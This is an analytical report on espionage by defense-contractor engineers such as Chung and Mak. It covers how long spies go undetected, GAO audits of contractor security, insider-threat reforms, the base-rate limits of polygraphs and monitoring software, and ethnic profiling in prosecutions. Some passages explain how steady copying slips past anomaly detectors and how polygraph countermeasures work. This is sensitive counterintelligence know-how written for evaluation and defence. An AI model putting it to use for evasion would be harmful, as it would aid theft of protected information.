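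Chung's burst of printing after his layoff notice in 2002 and Gong's copying in his last weeks at the sensor company both fit this pattern closely. John Charlton, an engineer who took early retirement from Lockheed in 1989 and resented the terms, left with classified documents about Navy stealth and anti-submarine programs. Four years later he began offering them for $100,000 to an undercover FBI agent posing as a buyer.

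Even a thorough check on departing staff would not have reached Chung until 17 years after he sent the B-1 manuals. When an engineer stays in the same job for decades, most of the harm may be done before he leaves.

### How long spies last, and the ones nobody has counted

The share of long espionage careers fell from 37 percent to 18 percent, which Herbig calls "a heartening finding for counterespionage". Herbig may be right, but some of the fall would have happened even if investigators had not improved.

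To see why, suppose a spy has a made-up 5 percent chance of being caught each year, no matter how long he has been spying. The share of spies still undetected is 95 percent after one year, about 90 percent after two, and 0.95ⁿ after *n* years. It falls to one half after about 13.5 years and one quarter after about 27.

Investigators searched Chung's house in 2006, 27 years after his 1979 letter. If a spy's chance of being caught each year was 5 percent, about one in four would last that long, and his case was unremarkable. If the chance was 20 percent, only about 1 in 400 would, and he was extraordinarily lucky or careful. Over the better-supported lag of 20 years, about 36 percent of spies would escape detection at the lower rate and about 1 in 87 at the higher.

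| Yearly chance of being caught | Half are caught within | Still undetected after 20 years | Still undetected after 27 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 36% | 25% |
| 20% | about 3 years | 1.2% | 0.24% |

Counting only the spies who were caught makes the typical career look shorter than it is. If 1,000 people begin spying in the same year and each has a 5 percent chance of being caught each year, investigators will have caught 401 of them after ten years. Half of those 401 will have lasted less than about four and a half years. A researcher working from the arrests would report that as the typical career, leaving out the 599 people still spying. The true figure is 13.5 years.

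Herbig's most recent group also lacks the cases that take longest to detect, because her count ends in 2015. Suppose again that spies have a constant 5 percent chance of being caught each year and that they start at an even pace within each period. Among those caught by 2015, the share who had lasted five years or more would be about 75 percent for the earliest group and 53 percent for the latest, even if investigators had not improved. The real share fell by half, a larger proportional drop, so detection may well have improved. Another possible cause is that the later group includes more leakers, who tend to be found quickly because their material appears in print.

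No single yearly chance of being caught fits the whole list. At 5 percent a year, about 1 spy in 20 should be caught in the first year, but 92 of the 209, or 44 percent, either were caught before passing anything or spied for less than a year. At 20 percent a year, a list of 209 would probably contain at most one person who lasted 27 years. This list has at least four: Chung, Larry Wu-Tai Chin (33 years, for China), Kendall Myers (about 30, for Cuba) and Carlos Alvarez (about 28, also for Cuba). Most likely, spies differ a great deal, as the thirteen engineers did, with many facing a high chance of being caught at the start and a smaller number, including Chung, facing a very low chance in any year.

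How long a spy operates is also different from how long it takes to find him. Ben-Ami Kadish, a mechanical engineer at an Army weapons center in New Jersey, lent classified documents to an Israeli official from 1979 to 1985. Agents arrested him in 2008, about 29 years after he began spying and 18 years after he retired.

Late discoveries like his have kept changing the record of earlier decades. When PERSEREC published its first study in 1992, its staff could not have known about Kadish, Chung, Myers, Alvarez or Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who had begun selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1979. All five began spying before 1980 and were arrested between 2001 and 2009. Any average length of spying calculated in 1992 for spies of the 1970s was therefore too short, and the one calculated in 2017 is probably still too short, by an amount nobody can know. Herbig's list would be the same even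 if another hundred spies from those years had retired and died without ever being suspected.

### Does long service mean safety?

Herbig's tables give the age at which spies began but not their years in the job, so they don't directly show whether employers are right to trust people more with every year of service, as many do. Half of those who began since 1990 were 40 or older, and five out of six were at least 30, so most were probably some way into their working lives. Kadish had worked at the arsenal for 16 years when he began. By 1979, Chung had been at Rockwell for six years and in the aerospace industry for about fifteen.

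Some people, however, were already spies when they were hired. Cuban intelligence recruited Myers and then directed him to look for a job with access to secrets. Cuba also recruited Marta Velazquez, later a lawyer at several federal agencies, when she was a graduate student. In such cases, a longer wait before granting access would only have delayed the damage.

If a future study found that two-thirds of spies began after their tenth year of service, that would not show that long-serving employees are more likely to spy. In a firm where everyone stays for 30 years and the chance of turning spy is the same each year, two-thirds of the spies would be expected to begin after the tenth year, because 20 of the 30 years come after it. The risk per employee at each career stage is the number of spies who began at that stage divided by the number of employees at that stage.

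Sex is the only trait for which Herbig provides a rough comparison with the workforce. Among spies who began since 1990, men outnumbered women by about ten to one, but she cites an estimate that four times as many men as women held government and military jobs with access to secrets. Dividing ten by four suggests that a man in such a job was about two and a half times as likely as a woman to spy, a much smaller difference than the raw count implies. Even that is rough, since many of these spies had no clearance. There is no such figure for length of service, so the data cannot show whether veterans are more or less likely to spy than newcomers.

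A clean record is some evidence that an engineer is not a spy. At a 5 percent yearly chance of being caught, 36 percent of people who had spied since their first day would still look clean after 20 years. Twenty clean years would therefore cut the odds that an engineer has been spying all along by a factor of a little less than three. At a 20 percent yearly chance, they would cut the odds by a factor of nearly 90. How much a clean record should reassure an employer therefore depends on how likely its checks were to find anything, and for most of Chung's career nobody was checking what he took home. Even a good record covers only the past, so it doesn't show whether an engineer who has been honest for 20 years would start spying if he ran into debt.

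## Audits of contractor security and the reforms that followed

Government inspectors do much of the security checking at defense contractors, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on their work in 2004, 2005, 2018 and 2026.

The agency that inspects contractors has changed its name twice since 1984. The Defense Investigative Service became the Defense Security Service, which the Defense Department merged in 2019 with two offices that investigated and cleared people. The resulting Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) both inspects companies and vets their staff.

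### Half as many inspections

GAO's *Industrial Security* (2004) reports that inspectors completed about 9,000 reviews of contractor sites in fiscal year 2002. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports 4,634 reviews in fiscal year 2025, although the number of sites had grown. The decline was already steep by fiscal year 2016. The inspectors' agency told Congress that about 60 percent of sites went without a review that year, a figure repeated in GAO's *Protecting Classified Information* (2018).

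| | 1984 | 2002–2004 | 2016–2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared sites | Nearly 14,000 | More than 11,000 | More than 12,000 | More than 12,500 |
| Inspectors | Fewer than 200 | 240 | About 8 in a typical field office | 329 field staff of all kinds |
| Sites per inspector | About 70 | About 46 | About 59 | Not comparable |
| Reviews | No figure | About 9,000 a year | About 40% of sites | 4,634, or about 37% of sites |

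Defense Department guidance sets a baseline of one review every 12 months for sites that hold classified material and every 18 months for most others. At the 2025 pace, an average site would wait about two years and eight months between reviews.

Part of the explanation is that inspectors have other work. In fiscal year 2016 they answered some 22,000 requests for advice, on matters such as preparing employees for trips abroad. The pandemic later stopped almost all visits, and the agency completed 49 reviews in fiscal year 2021.

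In 2023 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) told the Pentagon that it had the resources to give only 25 to 30 percent of cleared companies the oversight that the rules required. Of the solutions it proposed, it preferred adding 436 positions. By September 2025 the Pentagon office responsible had adopted none of the proposals. Officials there told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that the request had little connection to policy requirements or the industrial security mission and lacked supporting data.

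DCSA officials said that for every year a review is late, inspectors find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many weaknesses. If that multiplier compounds, a site three years overdue would have between 3.4 and 15.6 times as many, a range too wide to plan with. The estimate also comes from an agency that was asking for staff. Still, regional inspectors described the same pattern in 10 of GAO's 12 focus groups.

### What the inspectors measured

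One inspector can review a small office in a day if it holds no classified papers. A large plant may need a team that includes computer specialists and counterintelligence officers. The team compares the company's practices with the government's operating manual and rates the site.

In 2004 GAO found that the agency judged itself by how many reviews it finished on time and how complete the paperwork was. Field office chiefs chose about 550 of the 9,000 reports to check and concluded that 86 percent covered everything they should, but this check did not measure whether the companies' secrets were safe. Individual inspectors around the country kept the records in paper folders, and nobody analyzed them together.

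The auditors also looked at 93 security violations that companies had reported. Inspectors are supposed to decide whether each violation exposed classified information, because the government office that owns the information needs to know.

- In 39 cases the inspectors made no decision, including eight in which employees at one site had failed to secure a safe room.
- In 30 cases they used a category that the rules did not contain, such as "compromise cannot be determined".
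- In 24 cases they followed the rules.

Notification was slow too. Of 16 cases in which the agency did warn the owner of the information, 11 took more than 30 days.

The Defense Department accepted the recommendations but disputed the conclusion. It argued that GAO had never examined how well contractors protected their secrets, and that inspectors had rated contractors satisfactory in 99 percent of reviews. It said the problems with violation cases were only administrative. The department had a point, since GAO had shown a lack of measurement but not that secrets were leaking. But the 99 percent figure was weak evidence, because agency officials had told the auditors that they did not track ratings, and an inspector could rate a site satisfactory despite a failure that might well expose information.

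GAO's *Industrial Security* (2005) covered contractors with foreign owners or other foreign ties. The Defense Security Service later centralized its oversight of these contractors, and by June 2017 about 630 sites operated under agreements limiting foreign influence. These agreements restrict what a foreign parent company can see or decide, so they don't apply to an engineer at an American-owned company who offers to help another country.

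In 2017 the Defense Security Service told contractors in *An Agency in Transition* that adversaries were stealing from them at an unprecedented rate and that the old approach to oversight had to change. Instead of working from a standard worksheet, inspectors would help each site identify what a foreign state most wanted from it, then write a security plan based on that. The agency began pilots at four sites in 2018, before it had settled who would supply the intelligence or pay for the extra protection. In 2026 GAO again described reviews as checks on whether companies followed the manual, so the old approach had at least partly survived.

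Companies and inspectors recorded 815 security violations in fiscal year 2025. Most were mistakes that the companies reported themselves, and they mainly involved classified information ending up on an unclassified computer system. Inspectors also had 1,032 unresolved weaknesses on record that September. The largest groups concerned written procedures and training, and 137 were failures to make required reports, which can cover employees' foreign travel.

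Inspectors told GAO that some companies' self-inspections were a formality. One inspector described a company owner who also served as security officer and protested, "I don't have time for this. I'm an engineer."

DCSA has assigned about 5,000 lower-risk sites, which hold no classified material themselves, to a center that works remotely. In June 2025 the center had 58 staff. All 12 focus groups criticized it, though they consisted of regional employees whose offices would gain if the work and money came back.

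### Which of Chung's acts he had to report

The audits concern companies, but individuals also had duties under the security system. The table below compares the duty Carney described, to disclose foreign travel and contacts with foreign officials, with what Chung did.

| Conduct | Duty to report | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Trip to Beijing and Nanchang, 1985 | Yes, according to Carney, though the rule may not yet have been clear | Carney mentions no report |
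| About a dozen dated meetings with Chinese officials, 1990 to June 2001 | Yes, according to Carney | Carney mentions no report |
| Lectures in Beijing and Shanghai, April 2001 | Yes | The indictment alleged that he did not tell Boeing's security managers about his lecture trips |
| Trip for China's National Day, September 2002 | Unclear, because his job and his clearance both ended that year | No report mentioned |
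| Consul's visit to his home, November 2002, and trip to China, December 2003 | Probably none, if his clearance had already ended | No report mentioned |
| Boeing papers at home | Boeing prohibited it, but he had no evident duty to tell the government about unclassified papers | He did not ask his supervisor, according to Carney |

Neither judge made a finding on the allegation about the lecture trips, which is the only direct evidence that Chung broke a reporting rule.

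Carney also doesn't mention anyone asking Chung about his Chinese contacts before FBI agents did in April 2006, though someone may have. The government's clearance questionnaire has asked about foreign travel and contact with foreign governments since the 1990s. Chung should also have come due for a recheck under the intervals then in force, but neither opinion mentions one. Prosecutors would have had little reason to bring up a false answer on a form from 1998, for example, because it would have been too old to prosecute in 2008.

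If he had reported every dinner, his employer's security officer would have received a dozen notices over eleven years, several of them about the same friendly consul. But the 2004 auditors found that the inspector's folder on the site held the results of only the last two reviews, so somebody would have had to remember the earlier notices to see a pattern. The duty to report gave an honest employee's contacts some scrutiny and made concealment an offense in itself, but it could expose an employee who hid contacts only if someone compared his reports with another source.

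### Four reforms

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, after the Army intelligence analyst Chelsea Manning had copied hundreds of thousands of government documents for WikiLeaks. The order required every federal agency that runs or uses classified computer networks to set up a program to detect insiders who misuse them. A task force under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence wrote the minimum standards, issued in 2012. Agencies must monitor what people do on classified networks and let program staff see personnel, security and counterintelligence records together. The order covers contractors when they work on those government networks. It was meant to produce evidence like the logs that investigators used to identify Brinksman, the CIA contractor accused of leaking in 2026.

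In May 2016 the Defense Department changed its operating manual for cleared contractors to require each one to run an insider threat program, and gave them about six months to comply. Each company must name a senior official to lead the program, train employees to recognize and report warning signs, and monitor its classified systems. The program is meant to combine facts from different departments. For example, a manager may know that an engineer is angry about a layoff, while the computer staff know that he is copying files at night.

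The rule applies to five-person firms as well as to Boeing. Inspectors in six of the 12 focus groups told GAO that many companies were not running these programs effectively. One inspector asked a five-person company about its program and got the answer, "Well, we look at each other and that's it". That may be sensible in an office of five. Other inspectors described programs that had documents but no plan for carrying them out, which is more worrying at a company with thousands of engineers.

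In June 2017, Security Executive Agent Directive 3 set a single government-wide list of what people with clearances must report, and a rule that took effect in February 2021 applied it to contractors. Cleared employees must report personal foreign travel in advance, contact with anyone they know or suspect works for foreign intelligence, and continuing relationships with foreigners that involve affection or personal obligation. Read literally, this is narrower than the rule Carney described, because one polite dinner with a consul might not count, though an evening visit to the engineer's house by the consul and his wife and daughter probably would. Almost all of this information comes from the employees themselves, although colleagues must also report certain behavior they see in others.

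**Continuous vetting** replaces background checks at fixed intervals with automated searches that run all the time. The searches cover criminal and terrorism records, credit files, banks' reports of suspicious transactions, other public records, and foreign travel. When a search turns something up, DCSA staff first confirm that it concerns the right person and matters to the clearance. They may then ask for an explanation, help the person fix the problem, or move to suspend access. The Defense Department announced in October 2021 that it had enrolled everyone who held one of its clearances, about 3.6 million people including contractors.

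### What the vetting money buys

DCSA spent about $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year on vetting people between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, including both new background investigations and continuous vetting. Inspecting companies cost $163.2 million in fiscal year 2025, including early work on a new computer system. Agency officials told GAO that they have little freedom to move money from vetting to inspection.

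The department began building the computer system for the vetting in 2016 and planned to finish it in 2019, but GAO found it still incomplete in 2024 and published another critical review in September 2025.

GAO's 2026 audit of company inspections does not give the number of vetting alerts or how many led to action, and a single total would be hard to interpret anyway. Databases record arrests and unpaid debts whether or not the person is disloyal, but they do not record someone passing documents to a handler. Most alerts will therefore concern ordinary problems, and an agency could respond correctly to every alert without finding a spy.

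Alerts about money still have some bearing on espionage, because a third of the spies on Herbig's list had reported debt problems. A useful count would separate alerts about arrests and debts, alerts about unreported travel or unexplained foreign money, and cases that DCSA referred to the FBI as suspected espionage. The last number would probably be very small, but it would be the one that matters for this report.

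Suspicious contact reports, which companies file about outsiders who seem to be seeking protected information, relate more directly to espionage. According to GAO, companies sent more than 46,000 of them in fiscal year 2016, almost 18 percent more than the year before, while the staff who analyzed them grew by 7 percent. The reports depend on employees finding such approaches unwelcome. Chung, for example, took a day off work to host Gu Weihao at home, so he was unlikely to report the contact.

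### Would they have caught Chung, Mak or Gowadia?

Chung's finances would not have raised an alert, as far as the court record shows, but his travel might have. If a system had compared border records with his travel reports in 2001, it would have found the lecture trip only in the border records, if the indictment was right. That mismatch is a much better reason to ask questions than the trip itself, since many engineers born in China visit the country. But it would have come 16 years after the B-1 manuals. A similar comparison in 1985 could have caught that summer's trip, if he had concealed it.

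Continuous vetting and the reporting duties would have stopped applying to him when his clearance ended in 2002, just before he returned to Boeing as a contractor. The 2016 rule would have covered the company, but it requires monitoring only of classified systems, and he printed his specifications from a database of export-controlled data. Boeing was free to monitor that database, but a company that does only what the rule requires would miss the printing.

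The reforms would have been less likely to catch Mak. He held a clearance, Carney noted, so he would have been enrolled and required to report foreign contacts, which he would presumably have hidden. His brother carried the disk to the airport, so that delivery would not have appeared in Mak's own travel record. The papers were unclassified and he had written two of them himself, so even a company that monitored every computer would have struggled to tell his copying from his work.

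Gowadia had no clearance after 1997 and was self-employed, so none of the four reforms would have covered the nozzle design. Continuous vetting would have suited his case better than the other reforms, because if he had still been enrolled in 2002, banks' reports of suspicious transactions might have flagged his wire transfers from abroad.

One case, Moinian's, dates from the period when most of these reforms were in force. He began in 2017, a year after companies had to set up insider threat programs, and hid his Chinese contact on his questionnaires. Investigators reached him within about four years, far sooner than they reached Chung or Mak, but the public record does not show whether any of the reforms was responsible.

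### Counting compliance

The basic objection to all these figures is that they measure an agency's activity, and an agency cannot count the spies it misses. DCSA recorded 677,748 completed courses on industrial security in fiscal year 2025, a little under half of them by contractor staff, but that total does not show whether the courses prevented any thefts.

In 2004 the Defense Department relied on satisfactory ratings. The agency later wrote a strategic plan with goals tied to results, as GAO noted when it followed up on its recommendations. Yet in the 2026 audit, managers of the remote inspection center said they could measure outputs, such as alerts about the sites they monitor, but found it difficult to measure outcomes. Their difficulty is understandable, because nobody knows how many spies work at cleared companies and the share that inspectors find therefore can't be calculated.

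DCSA could test how well contractors detect spying by having a trusted employee copy several hundred marked files or leave a foreign trip unreported, then recording whether anyone noticed and how long it took. These tests would give the Pentagon some of the data it said was missing when DCSA asked for more inspectors. They would not show how many real spies exist, and people may behave differently once they expect a test.

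In August 2026 the Defense Department sent GAO a list of corrective steps, including better analytic tools for inspectors by December 2026 and a response to the staff shortage by the end of September 2027. All four of the 2026 recommendations remained open. Another of the steps is to revise how often inspectors must review sites. Concentrating visits on the riskiest sites may be wise when staff are scarce. But if the department required a review of every site once every three years, inspectors would need to complete about 4,200 a year, which is fewer than they complete now. The agency could then go from meeting less than 40 percent of its requirement to meeting all of it without visiting any more sites.

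## Tests of polygraphs, monitoring software and profiling

Researchers can test a screening tool on people whose guilt or innocence they already know, to measure how many honest people it accuses and how many guilty people it clears. Case records don't provide either number. For example, Harold Nicholson's polygraph test in 1995 led the FBI to a spy, but his case does not show how many loyal CIA officers did badly on the same test that year.

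### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph measures heart rate and other bodily reactions while a person answers questions, and an examiner judges from the charts whether the person is lying. The Energy Department, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, was screening staff with polygraphs when a committee of scientists reviewed the evidence on them in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003).

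The committee imagined a workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies. Examiners have to choose how strong a sign of deception must be for someone to fail.

| Threshold | Employees who fail | Spies caught | Spies missed | Honest employees who fail | Share of spies among those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1,606 | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5%, or 1 in 201 |
| Strict | 41 | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9%, or about 1 in 20 |

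The last column is the number of spies caught divided by the number of people who fail. At the lenient threshold, the test catches 80 percent of the spies and wrongly fails 16 percent of the honest employees. Honest employees outnumber spies by 999 to 1 here, so the test wrongly fails about 200 of them for every spy it catches. If half the workforce were spies, five out of six people who failed would be guilty.

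The same sum works for any tool. Let *p* be the base rate, meaning the share of the workforce who are spies, *s* the share of spies the tool flags, and *f* the share of honest people it flags. The share of spies among the people flagged is then

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If a test catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly fails 16 percent of honest employees, and one employee in 1,000 is a spy, about 1 in 200 of the people it flags is a spy. If only one employee in 10,000 is a spy, the share falls to about 1 in 2,000. In the committee's example, the test catches 8 spies at the lenient threshold and wrongly fails 1,598 honest employees. For half of the flagged people to be spies, the test could wrongly fail only 8 honest employees.

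Passing the test is also weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. At the strict threshold, 8 of the 9,959 people who pass are spies, or 1 in 1,245, compared with 1 in 1,000 among everyone tested. The committee noted that the Energy Department's program and some others failed only a small percentage of the people they tested, so their results were probably closer to the strict row.

Real polygraph screening is probably less accurate than the table suggests. The National Research Council committee assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person nine times out of ten, but the median in its laboratory data was 0.86. All 57 studies behind its accuracy estimates concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, where the examiner can ask something like "Did you take the file home yesterday?" A screening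 examiner has no such incident and must ask whether the employee ever gave classified information to an unauthorized person. If Chung's lawyers were right that he held nothing classified, he might have been able to answer no truthfully.

The committee also worried about countermeasures, the mental or physical tricks people use to control their reactions. An engineer with an experienced handler is more likely to learn them than a junior sailor trying to sell a manual, so the test may be least effective against the spies who go undetected longest. The National Research Council called the evidence as a whole "scanty and scientifically weak".

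The committee did see some value in screening, because people who believe the machine works may confess or decide not to apply for a sensitive job. But it advised that a failed test should only start a detailed investigation, and that no one should lose a job for failing. Doctors can follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, but the polygraph has no such follow-up. If the results of two polygraph tests were independent, repeating the test would reduce the number of honest people who fail from 1,598 to about 256. But a person who is anxious in the first test will probably be anxious in the second.

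The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* describes how the department narrowed its screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006 and 2007. At the lenient threshold, about 400 honest people would fail instead of about 3,200. The share of spies among everyone who fails would rise only if spies are more common in the most sensitive jobs.

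### Software tested on invented employees

Many companies now use software that looks for unusual behavior in the logs of employees' computers. Hardly any company will publish those logs, so researchers mostly test the software on simulated ones. These usually come from the CERT program at Carnegie Mellon University, which also studied employees who steal from their companies as they leave.

In *Bridging the Gap* (2013), Glasser and Lindauer explain how they generated the data for DARPA. Their program invents an organization and gives each employee friends, interests, a personality and a level of job satisfaction that changes over time. It then writes the logs that sensors on everyone's workstation would have recorded over 500 days. They added a few insider threats to this background, following plots developed with counterintelligence experts. In one plot, an employee whose group has shrunk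 through layoffs becomes unhappy, works irregular hours and uploads documents to Dropbox.

Detectors score well on these data. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (Elbasheer and Akinfaderin, 2025) describes a neural network trained only on honest users to reproduce ordinary behavior. The system flagged anyone whose records the network reproduced badly. On a test set of 384 users, it caught 173 of 174 insiders and wrongly flagged 12 of 210 honest users, a false-alarm rate of 5.7 percent.

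Nearly half the people in that test were guilty. At the same rates, testing the committee's 10,000 employees would flag all ten spies and about 570 honest people. That is a clear improvement on the lenient polygraph, but investigators would still have to look at 57 innocent people for every spy. Elbasheer and Akinfaderin also ran a test with 5 insiders and 120 honest users. The system flagged all five insiders and 7 to 10 honest users, depending on the method's final step.

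This imbalance affects much of the field. In *The Cert Dataset Decade*, Jurišić and Tomičić (2026) reviewed 131 studies that used the CERT data. Nearly half relied on version 4.2, in which 70 of 1,000 users are insiders. Fewer than a quarter used version 6.2, which has 5 insiders among 4,000 users, still 12 times the rate of one in 10,000. Jurišić and Tomičić call the result a "performance bubble". They also found that researchers rarely report how long a detector takes to notice an insider or how many alerts an analyst must read to find one, though an employer worried about another Chung would want both figures.

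Some researchers cut the data down further. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) describes a test on ten randomly chosen users from version 5.2 and "all 29 insiders" from version 6.2, which has only five by the review's count. Scores are hard to compare when researchers disagree about how many insiders the data contain.

#### Why the scores may not carry over

Glasser and Lindauer acknowledged that they had no real logs to copy and chose most of the settings without measurements behind them. Researchers can use the data to check that a program finds the heaviest users of USB drives, for example. They can't use it to learn whether real employees who use USB drives heavily are more likely to be spies, because the generated data only reflects what its makers assumed.

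In *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), five security experts rated the realism of 100 log entries from each of several sources on a scale from 1 to 5. Entries from the CERT dataset averaged 1.78, and some of its emails were strings of unrelated sentences. Entries from a competition among university students averaged 4.25, and those from the paper's own simulation, in which language models play the staff of a 20-person organization, averaged 4.20.

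The team then tested four detectors using the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of attacks detected. A perfect score is 1. The detectors scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on CERT and between 0.69 and 0.82 on the new data. When trained on CERT and tested on the new data, they typically labeled every honest record an attack. The new data are also invented, so the lower scores are no better as a forecast for a real company. But detectors that fail this way when moved from one invented dataset to another are unlikely to work immediately at a contractor such as Boeing.

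Language models can also serve as detectors. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) tested ten of them on 51 simulated days at an invented company with three problem employees. Some models with the same score for their final verdicts had false-alarm rates at the earlier sorting stage that differed by a factor of around a hundred. In one scenario an attacker telephones a colleague and then logs in under that colleague's name. The weaker models spotted the attack but blamed the colleague. With only three culprits, the ranking of the models could easily change in another test, but human investigators could make the same mistake from the same logs.

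A more promising method is to insert fictional malicious acts into records of real users' activity, as Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues do in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*. Because the honest behavior is real, the false alarms should be closer to what an employer would see. The detection rate still depends on how realistic the fictional acts are.

### When copying is the normal behavior

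Much of this software detects changes in behavior, and a person who has copied documents since his first month at work shows none. For example, a program might compare each day's printing with the same person's past by computing *z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *x* is today's page count, *μ* is his average and *σ* is his usual day-to-day variation, and raise an alert when *z* is above 3. An engineer might print 60 pages a day for work and another 41 to take home, the rate Chung's collection would imply if he had built it up evenly. His average would be 101 pages, so *z* would be zero on a typical day.

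He might escape notice even if he began in his fifth year. With a *σ* of 20 pages, the first 41 extra pages give a *z* of about 2, which is too low for an alert. After a few months, his average includes the new pages.

Comparing a spy with his colleagues works better than comparing him with his own past, because earlier spying can't make his current printing look normal. But if the standard deviation among engineers is 40 pages a day, he is only about one standard deviation above the average, and roughly one honest engineer in six prints at least that much. Adding up a whole year's printing would expose him if the differences among honest engineers were daily fluctuations that cancel out. If some of them have jobs that need more paper, the differences remain in the yearly totals.

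Elbasheer and Akinfaderin trained their detector only on honest users, whom they could identify because the data were labeled. A company has no such labels for its own staff, so if Chung's employer had trained a detector this way in 1995, it would have included Chung among the normal employees.

The CERT data can't show how well monitoring software would detect theft that lasts for decades. According to Jurišić and Tomičić, the slowest of the five plots in version 6.2 has a user searching another person's machine and emailing files home over three months. The whole simulation lasts 500 days, about a fifteenth of the 20 years between Chung's B-1 manuals and the FBI's first suspicion of him. They also report that detectors that combine activity by session, day and week cope better with slow theft, but a week is still very short compared with a theft that lasts for years.

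A burst of copying before departure is much easier to detect. If the engineer in the example printed 500 pages in one day, his *z* would be about 20. Three of the five plots involve someone who is leaving, looking for another job or reacting to layoffs. Chung's printing after his layoff notice and Gong's 3,600 files in four weeks are real examples of this pattern, so a good score on the CERT data is probably more relevant to them. Gong had been at the sensor company for only about three months when he began, so there was little earlier activity to compare, but thousands of files would stand out against almost any colleague's record.

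To detect an employee who copies documents at a steady rate, an employer needs to check whether the job requires each document, rather than whether the copying is unusual for that employee. A system that compared documents with assignments could have flagged the first of Chung's two Delta IV papers, if Boeing had stored it electronically and recorded who opened it. The system would have missed most of his shuttle papers, and Chi Mak's papers about his own projects.

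### Suspicion by national origin

Some officials have treated birthplace or ancestry as a sign of risk, and the argument for doing so starts with how China recruits. The law review version of *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* opens by quoting Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, who said in February 2018 that China was using "professors, scientists, students" in almost every FBI field office's area. The argument is that if Chinese officials seek out people with family or professional ties to China, investigators who ignore those ties miss useful information. Chung's case gives that premise some support, since Gu Weihao suggested a visit to relatives as cover.

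Mulvenon, in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, argues for a narrower version of profiling that considers nationality but not ethnicity. The distinction matters because a foreign government has legal power over its own citizens that it lacks over an American whose grandparents emigrated from that country.

Profiling by family origin has the same base-rate problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people hold clearances, 100 of them are spies, and 20,000 have family origins in the country that recruits the spies. If half of the spies came from those 20,000, people in that group would be about 49 times as likely to spy as everyone else. Even then, only 1 in 400 of them would be a spy, and investigators who watched nobody else would miss the other 50 spies. Watching only people of Chinese origin would also have left out three of the six people in this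 report's table of cases who worked for China, or allegedly did or hoped to. Chung, Mak and Gong were of Chinese origin, but Gowadia, Moinian and Brown, whose case is still only an allegation, were not.

False accusations, and accusations much graver than the evidence supported, have also done lasting damage. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, spent about nine months in solitary confinement after prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons data. They never charged him with passing secrets to China. He pleaded guilty to one count in 2000, and the judge publicly apologized to him (Kim, 2017, *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*).

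In 2014 prosecutors charged Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist in Ohio, over her use of a database on dams. They dropped the case the next year, before trial. In 2015 they accused Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, of sending China the design of a device for making superconducting films. They withdrew the charges after other physicists explained that his drawings showed a different device. Neither worked for a defense contractor, but an aerospace engineer who emails a colleague in China also risks having an investigator misread a technical drawing.

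#### What the prosecutions show

Andrew Kim, a lawyer, studied prosecutions under both parts of the Economic Espionage Act. His first study sampled 136 cases with 187 defendants, charged between 1997 and 2015. Kim found that most of the defendants since 2009 were of Asian heritage. His 2021 update, *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, covers 276 defendants in 190 cases up to 2020. The Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans that co-led the update, reports that Chinese and Asian defendants received twice as much jail time as Western defendants, and that the Justice Department was much more likely to publicize their cases.

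The rising share of Asian defendants is weak evidence of prejudice by itself. It could reflect more theft for China, more investigators looking for it, or both. Prison sentences are also hard to interpret, because economic espionage carries higher penalties than ordinary theft of trade secrets.

Case outcomes are more informative, because if prosecutors charge one group on thinner evidence, more of that group's cases should fail. Stanford SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act* reports that defendants of Chinese heritage faced more counts on average, that their cases more often ended in dismissal or acquittal, and that courts convicted them on fewer counts. Alleged victims' share prices also reacted much less when the defendant was of Chinese descent, which suggests that investors saw less harm in those cases. In *Red Scare?*, Fang and Li (2021) also examined ethnic prejudice,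 after reading Kim's work.

Dismissals also have other causes. Prosecutors sometimes drop a sound case to protect a secret source, and they may need such sources more often when a foreign government is involved. Mulvenon rejects Kim's method altogether. Lewis (2021), in *What We Know—and Know We Don't Know—About Economic Espionage and Being 'Chinese'*, stresses that much about the threat is unknown, so nobody can say what share of defendants would be Chinese under a fair system. On balance, the outcomes suggest that charging decisions against Chinese defendants were weaker, but they don't show how many of those defendants were innocent.

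Gorski and Toomey (2021), in *Commentary on Andrew Kim's White Paper*, argue that Kim's study understates the problem because it leaves out many people of Asian descent charged under other laws. This omission matters for the Justice Department's China Initiative because, according to MIT Technology Review, Economic Espionage Act charges made up only part of it, and from 2019 it largely targeted academic researchers, some of them for grant fraud or false statements.

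The department never published a full list of the program's cases. The same magazine later counted 77 cases and about 150 defendants, and found that roughly a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial by late 2021. The rest were not all failed prosecutions, because some cases were still open and some defendants were abroad. The department ended the program in February 2022. The head of its national security division said the program had fed a perception of bias, but he defended the prosecutors' motives.

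Rowe, writing in the *William & Mary Law Review*, found that courts had convicted almost all of the accused professors of some crime, but prosecutors had charged none of them with economic espionage. The convictions therefore do not show that the program was finding spies.

#### Who stops talking to investigators

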